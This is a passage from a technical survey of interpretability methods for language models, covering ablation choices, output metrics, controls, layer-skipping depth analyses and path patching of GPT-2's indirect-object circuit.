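If a component's average output is close to zero, zero ablation and mean ablation replace it with nearly the same vector. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports both kinds of ablation for small sets of units in several models. In five of them, including Llama and Mistral, the average activations were tiny, and the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more. In GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Much of the research on ablation uses GPT-2, so it may show larger disagreements between methods than newer models would.

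*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of ablating the same five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing the heads lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 points, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3 points.

The choice of replacement value matters more when an experimenter ablates most of the model to test a circuit. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), some circuits found with counterfactual ablation had an accuracy of 0.00 under mean ablation, while another kept 0.92. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits had a small advantage on the group of inputs they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation.

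### Measuring the change in the output

Besides the logit difference, three measures are common. The log-probability of the right token depends on the logits of all the other tokens, since the probabilities add up to one. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the right token comes top. The KL divergence compares the whole intact distribution p with the ablated distribution q:

KL = Σ over tokens v of p(v) log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

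A made-up model with three possible next words shows how the measures can give conflicting results. The correct next word is "Mary", and the experimenter removes head P, Q or R.

| | Mary | John | the | Logit difference | Log-probability | KL | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.79 | −0.51 | 0 | Mary |
| P removed | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.92 | 0.13 | Mary |
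| Q removed | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 1.79 | −1.20 | 0.25 | the |
| R removed | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 | −0.51 | 0.22 | Mary |

Removing P nearly erases the model's preference for Mary over John, but accuracy doesn't change. Removing Q halves the probability of both names, so the logit difference doesn't change. Removing R shifts probability from "the" to John, tripling John's probability, but Mary's log-probability stays the same. The KL divergence rises in all three cases, but it would also rise if a removal improved the answer.

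*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, October 2026) audits single-head ablation and shows the trouble with accuracy in a real model, GPT-2 small. Huang tested the model on two tasks. In the first, it reads four random words, then the first three again, and should continue with the fourth. In the second, it should add two numbers up to 20.

On the copying task, the model's accuracy was 99.5%, and the right word's average log-probability was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44. Removing one of the five heads that Huang selected lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, which reduces the probability by a third, to about 0.29. Accuracy doesn't reflect this drop if the right word is still the most likely one.

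Accuracy on the addition task was already 0.0%, so removing a head could not lower it. The average log-probability of the right answer was −7.44, and Huang's figures imply that removing one of the same five heads lowered it by 0.27. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would see no effect on addition and might wrongly take this as evidence that the heads are specialised for copying.

When accuracy is the only practical measure, it helps to choose inputs of medium difficulty. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of long chains of reasoning, tested its head ablations on 32 problems that the intact model solved between 10% and 90% of the time.

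A saturated measure can also make different kinds of ablation seem to agree. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied how models learn from examples to add one to the result of every sum. Zero, mean and input-specific ablation of the relevant heads all cut accuracy on the altered task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%. This supports the view that those heads matter for the altered task, but it can't show whether the three methods did equal damage, because every score was at the limit of its scale.

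### Removing the wrong thing

Huang began the audit with a mistake in existing code. GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers for each of the 12 heads in a layer, strings them together and multiplies them by one large output matrix. The attention block therefore returns a sum,

W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W₁₂z₁₂

where zₕ holds the 64 numbers from head h and Wₕ is that head's part of the output matrix. To remove head h, the experimenter has to set zₕ to zero before the multiplication. The faulty code waited for the finished sum and set 64 of its 768 entries to zero. This removed a slice of every head's contribution and left most of head h's own contribution in place.

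Across the 144 heads, the effects from the faulty code had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct effects, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001. The faulty code runs without an error message and produces a plausible ranking, so the mistake is easy to miss. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes the correct placement for mean ablation, which is to insert the average immediately before the output matrix.

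### Matched controls and held-out data

The top five of 144 measured heads will show large effects partly because the selection favours heads that happened to score high on that sample. Huang therefore split the 200 copying examples in half before measuring anything, used one half to choose the top five heads, and measured their effects on the other half.

The rank correlation between the two halves over all 144 heads was 0.974, so the ranking depended little on the particular examples. This correlation measures only repeatability, because both halves came from the same template and a faulty intervention could produce an equally stable ranking.

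To test whether the five chosen heads matter more than others, Huang compared them with 1,000 random sets of five heads. Huang also compared them with 1,000 random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set. Matching the layers matters because four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers, where damage passes through nearly the whole model.

| Heads | Average loss of log-probability | Range of the middle 90% of draws |
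|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No draw of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen heads. These figures all average the effects of removing heads one at a time, so they don't measure the effect of removing five heads at once.

Evidence that the heads matter specifically for copying was weaker. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139, but 7.8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least as large. In a single larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to report whatever the outcome, the difference fell to 0.056 and the share of random sets that matched or exceeded it rose to 27%. The difference was clear in DistilGPT2. The audit supports a real, repeatable effect of five heads in GPT-2 small, but does not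 show that the effect is specific to copying.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For most tasks, ablating the task's circuit hurt performance more than ablating a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLPs. But ablating another task's circuit hurt almost as much as ablating the task's own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Comparing a circuit only with random sets can't show whether the damage is specific to its task, because random sets contain few of the components that every task needs.

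A large ablation can also leave too few components for a separate control. The largest ablation in *Thought Anchors* removed 512 heads, including more than half the heads in some layers. In those layers, the control set had to include some of the heads under test.

### Activations that never occur naturally

The most serious objection to ablation is that the altered stream may be unlike any that the later layers learned to process in training. Those layers may then malfunction for reasons that have little to do with the removed component's role. Huang concedes that this could partly explain the audit's own figures, because the audit ablated components only by setting their outputs to zero.

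Replacing a head's output with its average can introduce a value that the head never writes. For example, a head that writes +1 and −1 equally often has an average of 0. Resampling instead uses an output that the head wrote for another sentence, but adds it to the current sentence's residual stream.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three common interventions and found that all three produced activations that differed from natural ones. They call such a difference harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later layers, for instance because their weights map it to zero. It is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

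They illustrate this with a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its units computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero on every natural input of either class. An experimenter tries to turn B inputs into A inputs by adding the average difference between the classes, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The B input (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, the other units output zero, and the network classifies the input as A. The experimenter gets the expected result, but it comes from a unit that plays no part in how the network normally classifies inputs as A.

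Comparisons with random heads don't rule out that zeroing a head does damage by putting the residual stream in an unnatural state. In Huang's audit, zeroing random heads did less than a tenth of the damage, which suggests that an unnatural stream alone doesn't cause it. But zeroing a head with a large average output moves the stream further from its usual state than zeroing one with a small output, and the random heads were matched by layer but not by the size of this disturbance.

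Another reply is to repeat the experiment with a gentler replacement. Li and Subramani did this with mean ablation, and their conclusions held. But Li and Janson found that, for the median component, zero ablation does about nine times as much damage as replacing the output with the best constant. This suggests that much of the damage in older studies of GPT-2 small was avoidable.

In response to this objection, *Thinking Sparks!* treats a large effect of zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the heads to be present, and draws no conclusion about how they work in normal use.

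Liu and Chen tested the objection directly in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026). They planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on all test prompts but could become active after an intervention. Liu and Chen could switch them off, so they knew which interventions had given the expected answer only because of a planted pathway.

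On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying these false successes, which tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen got better results by testing the later layers. They restricted each later MLP neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared.

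In the original models, with nothing planted, the same test showed that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. None of the successful patches of the whole stream at one position did. The only suspicious results came from a search in Qwen2.5-7B that had to avoid the directions the model normally uses.

This is encouraging for patching, but the test misses a lot. It caught at most 2.6% of the false successes when the planted pathways kept every neuron within its usual range and only the combination of neuron values was unnatural. It also covers only MLP neurons at the last position. Liu and Chen studied interventions meant to change an answer and didn't test zero ablation, where the objection is strongest.

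### What one number leaves open

Even in a well-controlled experiment, a component's measured effect holds only for the state the rest of the model was in. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of scoring an attention head. One puts the head's output from a counterfactual sentence into a run on the original sentence, and the other restores the head's original output in a run on the counterfactual sentence. The two scores differ by an interaction term, which measures how much the head's effect depends on the computation that bypasses it.

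For GPT-2 small on IOI, the rankings of heads from the two swap directions correlated at 0.919 when the counterfactual sentence only exchanged the two names, and at 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of the change in the head's output, the change in the rest of the stream and the curvature of the later computation. Results therefore depend less on the direction of the swap when the counterfactual sentence differs only slightly from the original.

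Altering one component at a time also can't show whether that component's effect would stay the same if another component changed. If A feeds B, altering A makes B recompute, and altering B leaves A normal. Neither experiment measures B's own effect after A has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measured this for two heads in the IOI circuit. The later head copies the right name to the output, and the earlier head steers the later one away from the repeated name. With the later head's output fixed, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size. The single-head measurement still held in this case, but checking this required two additional interventions.

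Measuring the output also doesn't show how the removed component affected it. Three of Huang's five heads are in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Removing any one of them could have changed the prediction directly or through any of the 132 heads and 12 MLPs that come after it, and the loss of log-probability combines the effects of all these routes into a single number. A small effect could mean that no later component uses the head's output, or that several do and self-repair hides the loss.

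## Skipping a layer and measuring the change in every later layer

An experimenter can trace the effect of removing a component by recording the output of every later component as well as the model's final output. This takes the least compute when the components are whole layers. A model with 80 layers has 3,160 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and one normal run plus one altered run per layer covers all of them for a given prompt. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, made these measurements on the Llama and Qwen families to find out whether deep models build complex results out of simpler ones or just spread the same kind of computation over more layers.

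### The relative change in a layer's contribution

Write cₗ for what layer l adds to the stream. The experimenter runs the model once and records every cₗ. She then runs it again with layer s adding nothing (a zero ablation of the whole layer), lets the later layers respond, and records their new contributions c′ₗ. For each later layer l,

relative change = ‖cₗ − c′ₗ‖ / ‖cₗ‖

A value of 0 means that layer l adds the same vector as before. The value is 1 if the layer adds nothing, and 2 if it adds the negative of that vector.

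A made-up model has three layers, a single token position, no normalisation and a stream of two numbers, which starts at (1, 0). Layer 1 adds (0, 2). Layer 2 adds 1 plus the stream's second entry to the first entry, and adds 4 to the second entry. Layer 3 adds the stream's first entry to the second.

| | Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds | Layer 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (0, 2) | (3, 4) | (0, 4) |
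| Layer 1 skipped | (0, 0) | (1, 4) | (0, 2) |
| Relative change | | 2/5 = 0.4 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

The measure has no sign, so a layer that loses information it needed and a layer that compensates for the loss can get the same score. It also depends on how much the later layer normally writes. In the made-up network from the introduction, removing A halves what B writes, a relative change of 0.5. C goes from 0 to 2, so its relative change is 2 divided by zero. A layer that writes almost nothing until something fails will therefore have a very large score. Csordás and colleagues cap the colour scale of their maps at 1, so changes of 100% and 1,000% get the same colour.

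### Cascades and direct dependence

In the example, skipping layer 1 changes layer 3 by 0.5, although layer 3 never uses the entry that layer 1 writes to. The change reaches layer 3 through layer 2. To detect such cascades, Csordás and colleagues also measure a local effect. Starting from the intact run, they subtract layer s's contribution from the input to layer l alone and recompute only layer l. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) use the same variant in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* and stress that the change never travels beyond layer l.

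In the intact run, the input to layer 3 is (4, 6). Without layer 1's contribution, the input is (4, 4), and layer 3 still adds (0, 4). The local effect on layer 3 is therefore 0, so the whole 0.5 change came from the cascade. The local effect on layer 2 is still 0.4, because no layer lies between it and layer 1.

Skipping a layer measures its total effect on a later layer, and the local variant measures its direct effect. If the total effect is large and the direct effect is small, the change came through the layers in between. A small total effect with a large direct effect suggests that those layers compensated for the missing vector.

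The local variant also has weaknesses. It gives layer l a stream that lacks layer s's vector but still contains everything the layers in between computed from it, a combination that no run of the model produces. Because of normalisation, layer l's output may also change slightly even if it doesn't depend on any direction that layer s writes to.

Another variant isolates the effect on later tokens. The experimenter picks a position in the text, skips layer s only up to that position, and measures the change only after it. Because only attention moves information between positions, any change means that the computation at later tokens depended on what the layer wrote at earlier ones.

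### Results on Llama 3.1 70B

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers wrote, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less. In the later-token variant, skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top.

When Csordás and colleagues measured the change in the output probabilities at all positions, skipping a late layer still had about as much effect as skipping an early one. The late layers mattered little only for predictions at later tokens. The researchers interpret this to mean that the first half of the network gathers and combines information, while each layer in the second half adjusts the current prediction more or less independently of the others.

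Other measurements change at about the same depth. Near the middle, layers begin to add much shorter vectors relative to the stream, and the drop is sharpest for attention. Most contributions point partly against the stream in the first half, which would erase some of what it holds, and along it in the second half. Csordás and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer to get a token prediction there. These predictions begin to approach the final one around the same point.

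The local map for later tokens is mostly dark, with isolated bright pairs of layers that are sometimes far apart. Csordás and colleagues interpret these pairs as mechanisms that span several layers, such as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In their study of the Hydra effect, McGrath and colleagues also found that the attention layers of a language model were loosely coupled.

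A different intervention supports the later-token result. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) replaced the states of earlier tokens with random vectors at a chosen layer, in four models and on four tasks. This often had little or no effect on performance in the top 30% to 50% of the layers, but in earlier layers it could reduce performance to chance.

### Ten prompts and their maxima

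The main maps use ten random problems from GSM8K. Csordás and colleagues chose mathematics because earlier studies had found it the most sensitive to missing layers. But a dependency that none of the ten problems involves will look dark, and ten prompts give little idea of how much the maps would vary with another ten.

Each cell also shows the largest relative change over all tokens and prompts. Csordás and colleagues chose the maximum over the average because a late layer might matter only in the rare cases that need deep computation. A bright cell means that at least one token changed a great deal, so the strong effects of early layers may be much weaker on a typical token. A dark cell is better evidence, because it shows that no token in the sample changed much. Adding prompts can brighten a cell but never darken it, so maps from samples of different sizes aren't comparable.

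Using the maximum weakens Csordás and colleagues' interpretation of the output changes. They measure each change as the length of the difference between two probability vectors, which can't exceed √2. A single token with two close candidates could push the maximum well towards that limit. Their finding that late layers matter as much as early ones therefore shows that skipping each late layer changed some prediction considerably, but not that it usually does. They also cite a study in which removing half of a model's layers caused little loss on a general-knowledge exam, though the loss on mathematics was greater.

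Extreme positions can also dominate a maximum. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports that the length of the residual stream vector at the first token of Llama-3.1-8B spikes by a factor of 310 at layer 2. Such a token could set the value of many cells in the all-token map. The later-token variant avoids this because it doesn't measure the first position.

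### Other sizes, other training, other data

The pattern recurred in the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and, less strongly, in two Qwen 3 models. In Qwen 3 32B, however, layers hardly built on computations at earlier tokens until around layer 40, where a single layer drew on nearly everything before it.

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended the experiment to twelve models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. At every size, layers in the second half had much less influence. A third of the models had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write out long chains of reasoning, but their maps showed no greater use of the later layers. Hu and colleagues conclude that such models reason better because they use more tokens rather than more computation per token.

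Protein models have a similar architecture to language models, but their tokens are amino acids, and many fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues studied 26 protein models from seven families on 40 protein sequences in *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026). In the masked models, which have no later tokens in the usual sense, they hid 15% of the tokens, skipped a layer at a random subset of positions, and measured the effect on the hidden tokens outside that subset.

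Late layers again had weak effects, and in most families the contrast with earlier layers grew with model size. In ESM2 it was visible at 35 million parameters and clear from 150 million. ProGen3, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, showed the same pattern, but the contrast didn't grow with size. In ESM3, which takes both protein sequences and structures as input, the early layers had the weakest effects instead. Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers mainly bring the two kinds of input into a common form.

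The training method also affects how much a transformer of a given size and shape uses its late layers. Kapl and colleagues trained 24-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters, some at full depth from the start and others grown from a smaller model by repeatedly copying blocks of four middle layers into it. The grown models depended more on their late layers, and within each middle block the third layer drew directly on almost every layer before it. The better of two growing methods produced a score of 18.6% on mathematical word problems, against 13.8% for ordinary training, with about 22% less computation.

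### Two meanings of effective depth

Researchers often summarise such results as a model's effective depth, meaning the layer at which it stops combining information and begins to refine its prediction. Hu and colleagues locate it in three ways, none of which uses the skip maps. One takes the layer where contributions switch from pointing against the stream to pointing along it. The other two use the logit lens, and take the layer where the KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum or where the overlap with the final top five tokens first exceeds 0.3. These are the results for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, as a fraction of all layers:

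| Parameters | Layers | Change of direction | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The fractions change little with model size but depend heavily on the measure. Under the measure in the last column, almost the whole network is effective. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures can also be unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the KL method gives layer 1 on GSM8K and layers 20 and 24 on two other tasks.

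Csordás and colleagues use a depth score instead, which does come from the skip experiments. It is the average layer number, with each layer weighted by its effect eₗ on later tokens:

depth score = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

The score did not rise on harder mathematics problems or on questions that required more steps to connect the facts. If harder problems needed longer chains of computation, it should have risen with difficulty.

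Gahtan and colleagues use "effective depth" for an unrelated quantity. They ask how many clearly different states the stream passes through, given the average similarity ρ(k) between states that are k layers apart:

effective depth = L / [1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)]

Here L is the number of layers. In models with at least 7 billion parameters, the result was between 1.15 and 2.30. This doesn't show that a model needs only two layers, because the stream is a running sum, so neighbouring states are bound to be similar. Gahtan and colleagues prove that even if every layer added a completely new direction, the formula would give 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 for any number of layers. They therefore warn against taking a low value as evidence of unused layers.

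### Why late layers might have weak effects

A layer's contribution has little effect on later layers if it is short relative to the stream, whatever it contains. If a late layer adds a vector 2% as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the stream turns by about one degree, and later layers receive almost the same normalised input as before. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that this is a flaw of the architecture. The stream grows with depth, so late layers would have to add longer vectors to have the same influence, and weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, discourages that. They built a transformer in which a layer's influence doesn't depend on the stream's length, and it trained better than the standard design, especially in very deep models.

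That result shows that the growth of the stream has a drawback, but not that late layers would build on one another without that growth. Kapl and colleagues also tested an existing method that limits the growth, and the resulting model had a lower depth score than the ordinary one. Dividing each relative change by the length of the skipped contribution would help distinguish a layer that writes little from one whose output later layers don't use.

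The architecture explains part of the later-token result. Layers near the top have few attention layers above them to carry their output to later tokens, and the last layer has none. This explains why a layer's total influence on later predictions would decline gradually with depth, but not why it would drop sharply in the middle. It also doesn't explain weak effects between neighbouring layers, since every layer except the last has an attention layer directly above it.

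Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) attribute a larger role to the late layers in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. On multiple-choice questions, they found that the valid answers rise to the top of the predictions in the first half of the network and that the model chooses among them in the second half. To test this in Pythia-6.9B, they took the residual stream at the answer position from a question about sentiment and inserted it, at the same layer, into a run on an exam question. The model still answered with A, B, C or D after an early insertion, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one.

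So the set of possible answers is settled by about the middle of the network, which fits the account of Csordás and colleagues. But "refining the prediction" may then include choosing the answer. If all four letters were already among the top five, a measure such as top-five overlap would hardly change when the model made that choice.

The two groups also seem to disagree about difficulty, but both results can hold because Gupta and colleagues compared tokens, while Csordás and colleagues compared whole problems. Gupta and colleagues found that the first token of a factual answer takes more layers to emerge than the tokens after it.

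The strongest evidence that late layers work independently comes from changing their order. Kapl and colleagues reversed runs of four consecutive layers, which did comparatively little damage near the top of their ordinarily trained model. The damage should have been greater if each of those layers needed the previous one's result. But order would also matter less if the layers' contributions were very short, so the test doesn't rule out stream length as the explanation.

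Late layers can be independent and still useful. Across 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted benchmark scores even after they accounted for width. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the part of a model's prediction error due to limited depth is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so doubling the layers would roughly halve that part, even if the new layers make only small adjustments.

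### How much of the graph a prediction needs

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) keep a small part of the network and remove the rest, which is nearly the reverse of skipping one layer. They split the computation into edges, such as the vector that one head carries from one token to another. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about five million edges on a text of 100 tokens. Their method, s-Trace, starts from the final state at the last token and repeatedly adds the edge whose vector is largest relative to the others that enter the same point. They then set all the edges it did not add to zero and compare the prediction with the full model's.

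In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely token, and about 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the probability. At 0.1%, most of the edges came from the early and early-middle layers. The number of edges needed grew roughly exponentially with the share of probability recovered, and the added edges came increasingly from late layers and attention heads. Kervadec and colleagues attribute this growth to many fairly independent paths that each add a little.

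This resembles the two halves in the skip maps, but it is only partly independent evidence. The method ranks edges by size, and the residual stream is one of the edges it ranks. Late layers write vectors that are short relative to the stream, so the method tends to add their edges late, whatever they contribute. The causal test that follows zeroes everything else and shows that the chosen edges suffice, but not that they are the smallest sufficient set or the ones that matter most.

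### From layers to heads

Skipping a layer of Llama 3.1 70B removes its 64 attention heads and its MLP at once, and their effects on a later layer may add up or cancel out. If skipping layer 10 causes a large change in layer 30, the measurement doesn't show which head in layer 10 caused the change, which component in layer 30 responded, or whether the change arrived through a query, a key or a value.

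Dark cells can hide strong dependencies between heads. Suppose the 65 components of a later layer write vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. If one head loses its entire output, the layer's contribution changes by 1/√65 of its length, or about 12%, which appears as a dark cell on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

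## Tracing an effect from one attention head to another

Patching a single head locates the source of an effect more precisely than skipping a whole layer, but the head's altered output still reaches every later component. Path patching limits the change to one path through the model. Wang and colleagues introduced the method to work out how GPT-2 small solves the IOI task.

### The four passes

Path patching needs a sender (an attention head), a receiver and two inputs. The original input might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For the second input, Wang and colleagues filled the same template with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". The second input has no correct completion because no name occurs twice.

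1. Run the model on the second input and record every head's output.
2. Run the model on the original and record the same outputs.
3. Run the original again, but give the sender its output from the second input. Freeze every other head at its original output, and let the MLPs and the normalisation recompute. Record what the receiver would now get as input.
4. Run the original once more and change only that input to the receiver. Let everything after the receiver respond, and measure the logit difference.

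Freezing the other heads in the third pass stops them from passing the change along. In the fourth pass the sender's output is back to normal, so the earlier change to it can affect the prediction only through the receiver. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the score is the sender's direct effect on the logits. "Direct" has a looser meaning here than in the introduction, because the effect may pass through MLPs, but not through other attention heads.

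### Reaching a head through its query, key or value

An attention head computes its queries, keys and values from the same residual stream, but an experimenter can change one of them without changing the others. Suppose a head at the end of the sentence gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.8 and "John" a weight of 0.2. The head copies the names it attends to, raising each name's logit by 5 times its weight, so it adds 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

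A sender that writes at the last token can change the head's query there. If the new query gives both names a weight of 0.5, the head adds 0, even though the values at the names haven't changed. A sender that writes at "Mary" can't change that query, but it can change the key and the value at "Mary". If the new key changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, the head adds 1. If instead the new value no longer favours either name, the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2 and the head adds −1.

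Separating a sending head's effects on a receiving head shows whether the sender affects where the receiver attends or what it copies. Patching the whole receiving head would mix these effects.

### The IOI circuit from the output backwards

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits. They tested every head as a sender to the final residual stream, kept those with large effects, and then looked for the heads that affect them. The table lists the groups they found, from earliest to latest. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

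| Group | Heads | Writes at | Attends mainly to | Main route onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | second "John" | first "John" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | second "John" | "went" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | queries of the name movers |
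| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | logits |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | logits, with the opposite sign |

The other eight of the 26 heads are backup name movers, which take over when the name movers are gone.

Patching the path from any of the three name movers to the logits sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, then by the unembedding. For the name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers also attend to names, but they lower those names' logits.

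Wang and colleagues patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries and found four heads for which this lowered the logit difference. They called these S-inhibition heads, where "S" stands for the subject, John. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". So the S-inhibition heads normally reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name.

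A second experiment separated two signals in these heads' output: which name occurs twice, and where it first occurred. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave" has the same repeated name as the original but reverses the position. "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave" keeps the position and changes the name. Wang and colleagues took the S-inhibition heads' output from sentences like these and put it into runs on the original. This gave the following logit differences:

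| Repeated name | Same position | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits all six values, with a mean error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

Here p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1 for the same name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. When both signals mark Mary as the repeated name, the name movers attend to "John" and copy it, and the model favours John almost as strongly as it normally favours Mary.

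This experiment replaced the heads' whole output and let all later components respond, so its results include any effects that don't pass through the name movers' queries.

**From the second "John" to the S-inhibition heads.** The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so information about the first "John" must already be present at that position. Path patching into their values identified two duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, and two induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9. Replacing these groups' output with output from sentences with an altered position signal had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using output from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore seem to supply the position signal but not the name.

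The remaining three heads in the two groups (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) support the right answer through the S-inhibition heads' keys. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 work against the right answer through those keys but support it through the values. Ablating a whole head would add these opposing effects together.

**From the previous-token heads to the induction heads.** Two previous-token heads record at "went" that the token before it was "John". An induction head at the second "John" can then find "went" by matching its query to the key there. An induction head would normally copy "went" as its prediction. In this circuit, the induction heads' output instead points to the first "John", but Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

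The circuit distinguishes the two names by which one is repeated, so repeating "Mary" as well should make the model fail. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then gave John a higher probability than Mary in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they added a sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra text alone didn't cause the failures.

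### The same links in other tasks and larger models

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found the same main groups of heads in GPT-2 medium. The one active negative head in that model attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the subject's logit, which helps the model answer correctly.

Merullo and colleagues then used a different task to test the link between inhibition heads and mover heads. The prompt lists three coloured objects, and the model has to name the colour of one. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours and gave the mover heads no useful signal. When they forced three inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 81.5%. It reached 93.7% when they also forced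 the negative head to do so.

The experimenters had in effect supplied the answer by marking the wrong colours, so higher accuracy alone is weak evidence. The mover heads provide better evidence, because their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, as expected from the IOI circuit, and their attention to the right colour rose slightly.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, patched queries and values separately in newer models, including Google's Gemma-2-9B. The model is told which objects are in which boxes and that two boxes have had their contents swapped, then has to say what one of them now holds. 38 of Gemma's 672 heads were enough to choose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads.

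One group of these heads also transmits a position. Oh and Demberg replaced its attention pattern with the one from a prompt where the answer was in a different position. The logit of the object at that position in the original prompt rose by 6.79. In a control where only the objects differed, the logit of the other prompt's object rose by 0.26, so the attention pattern carried position rather than object identity.

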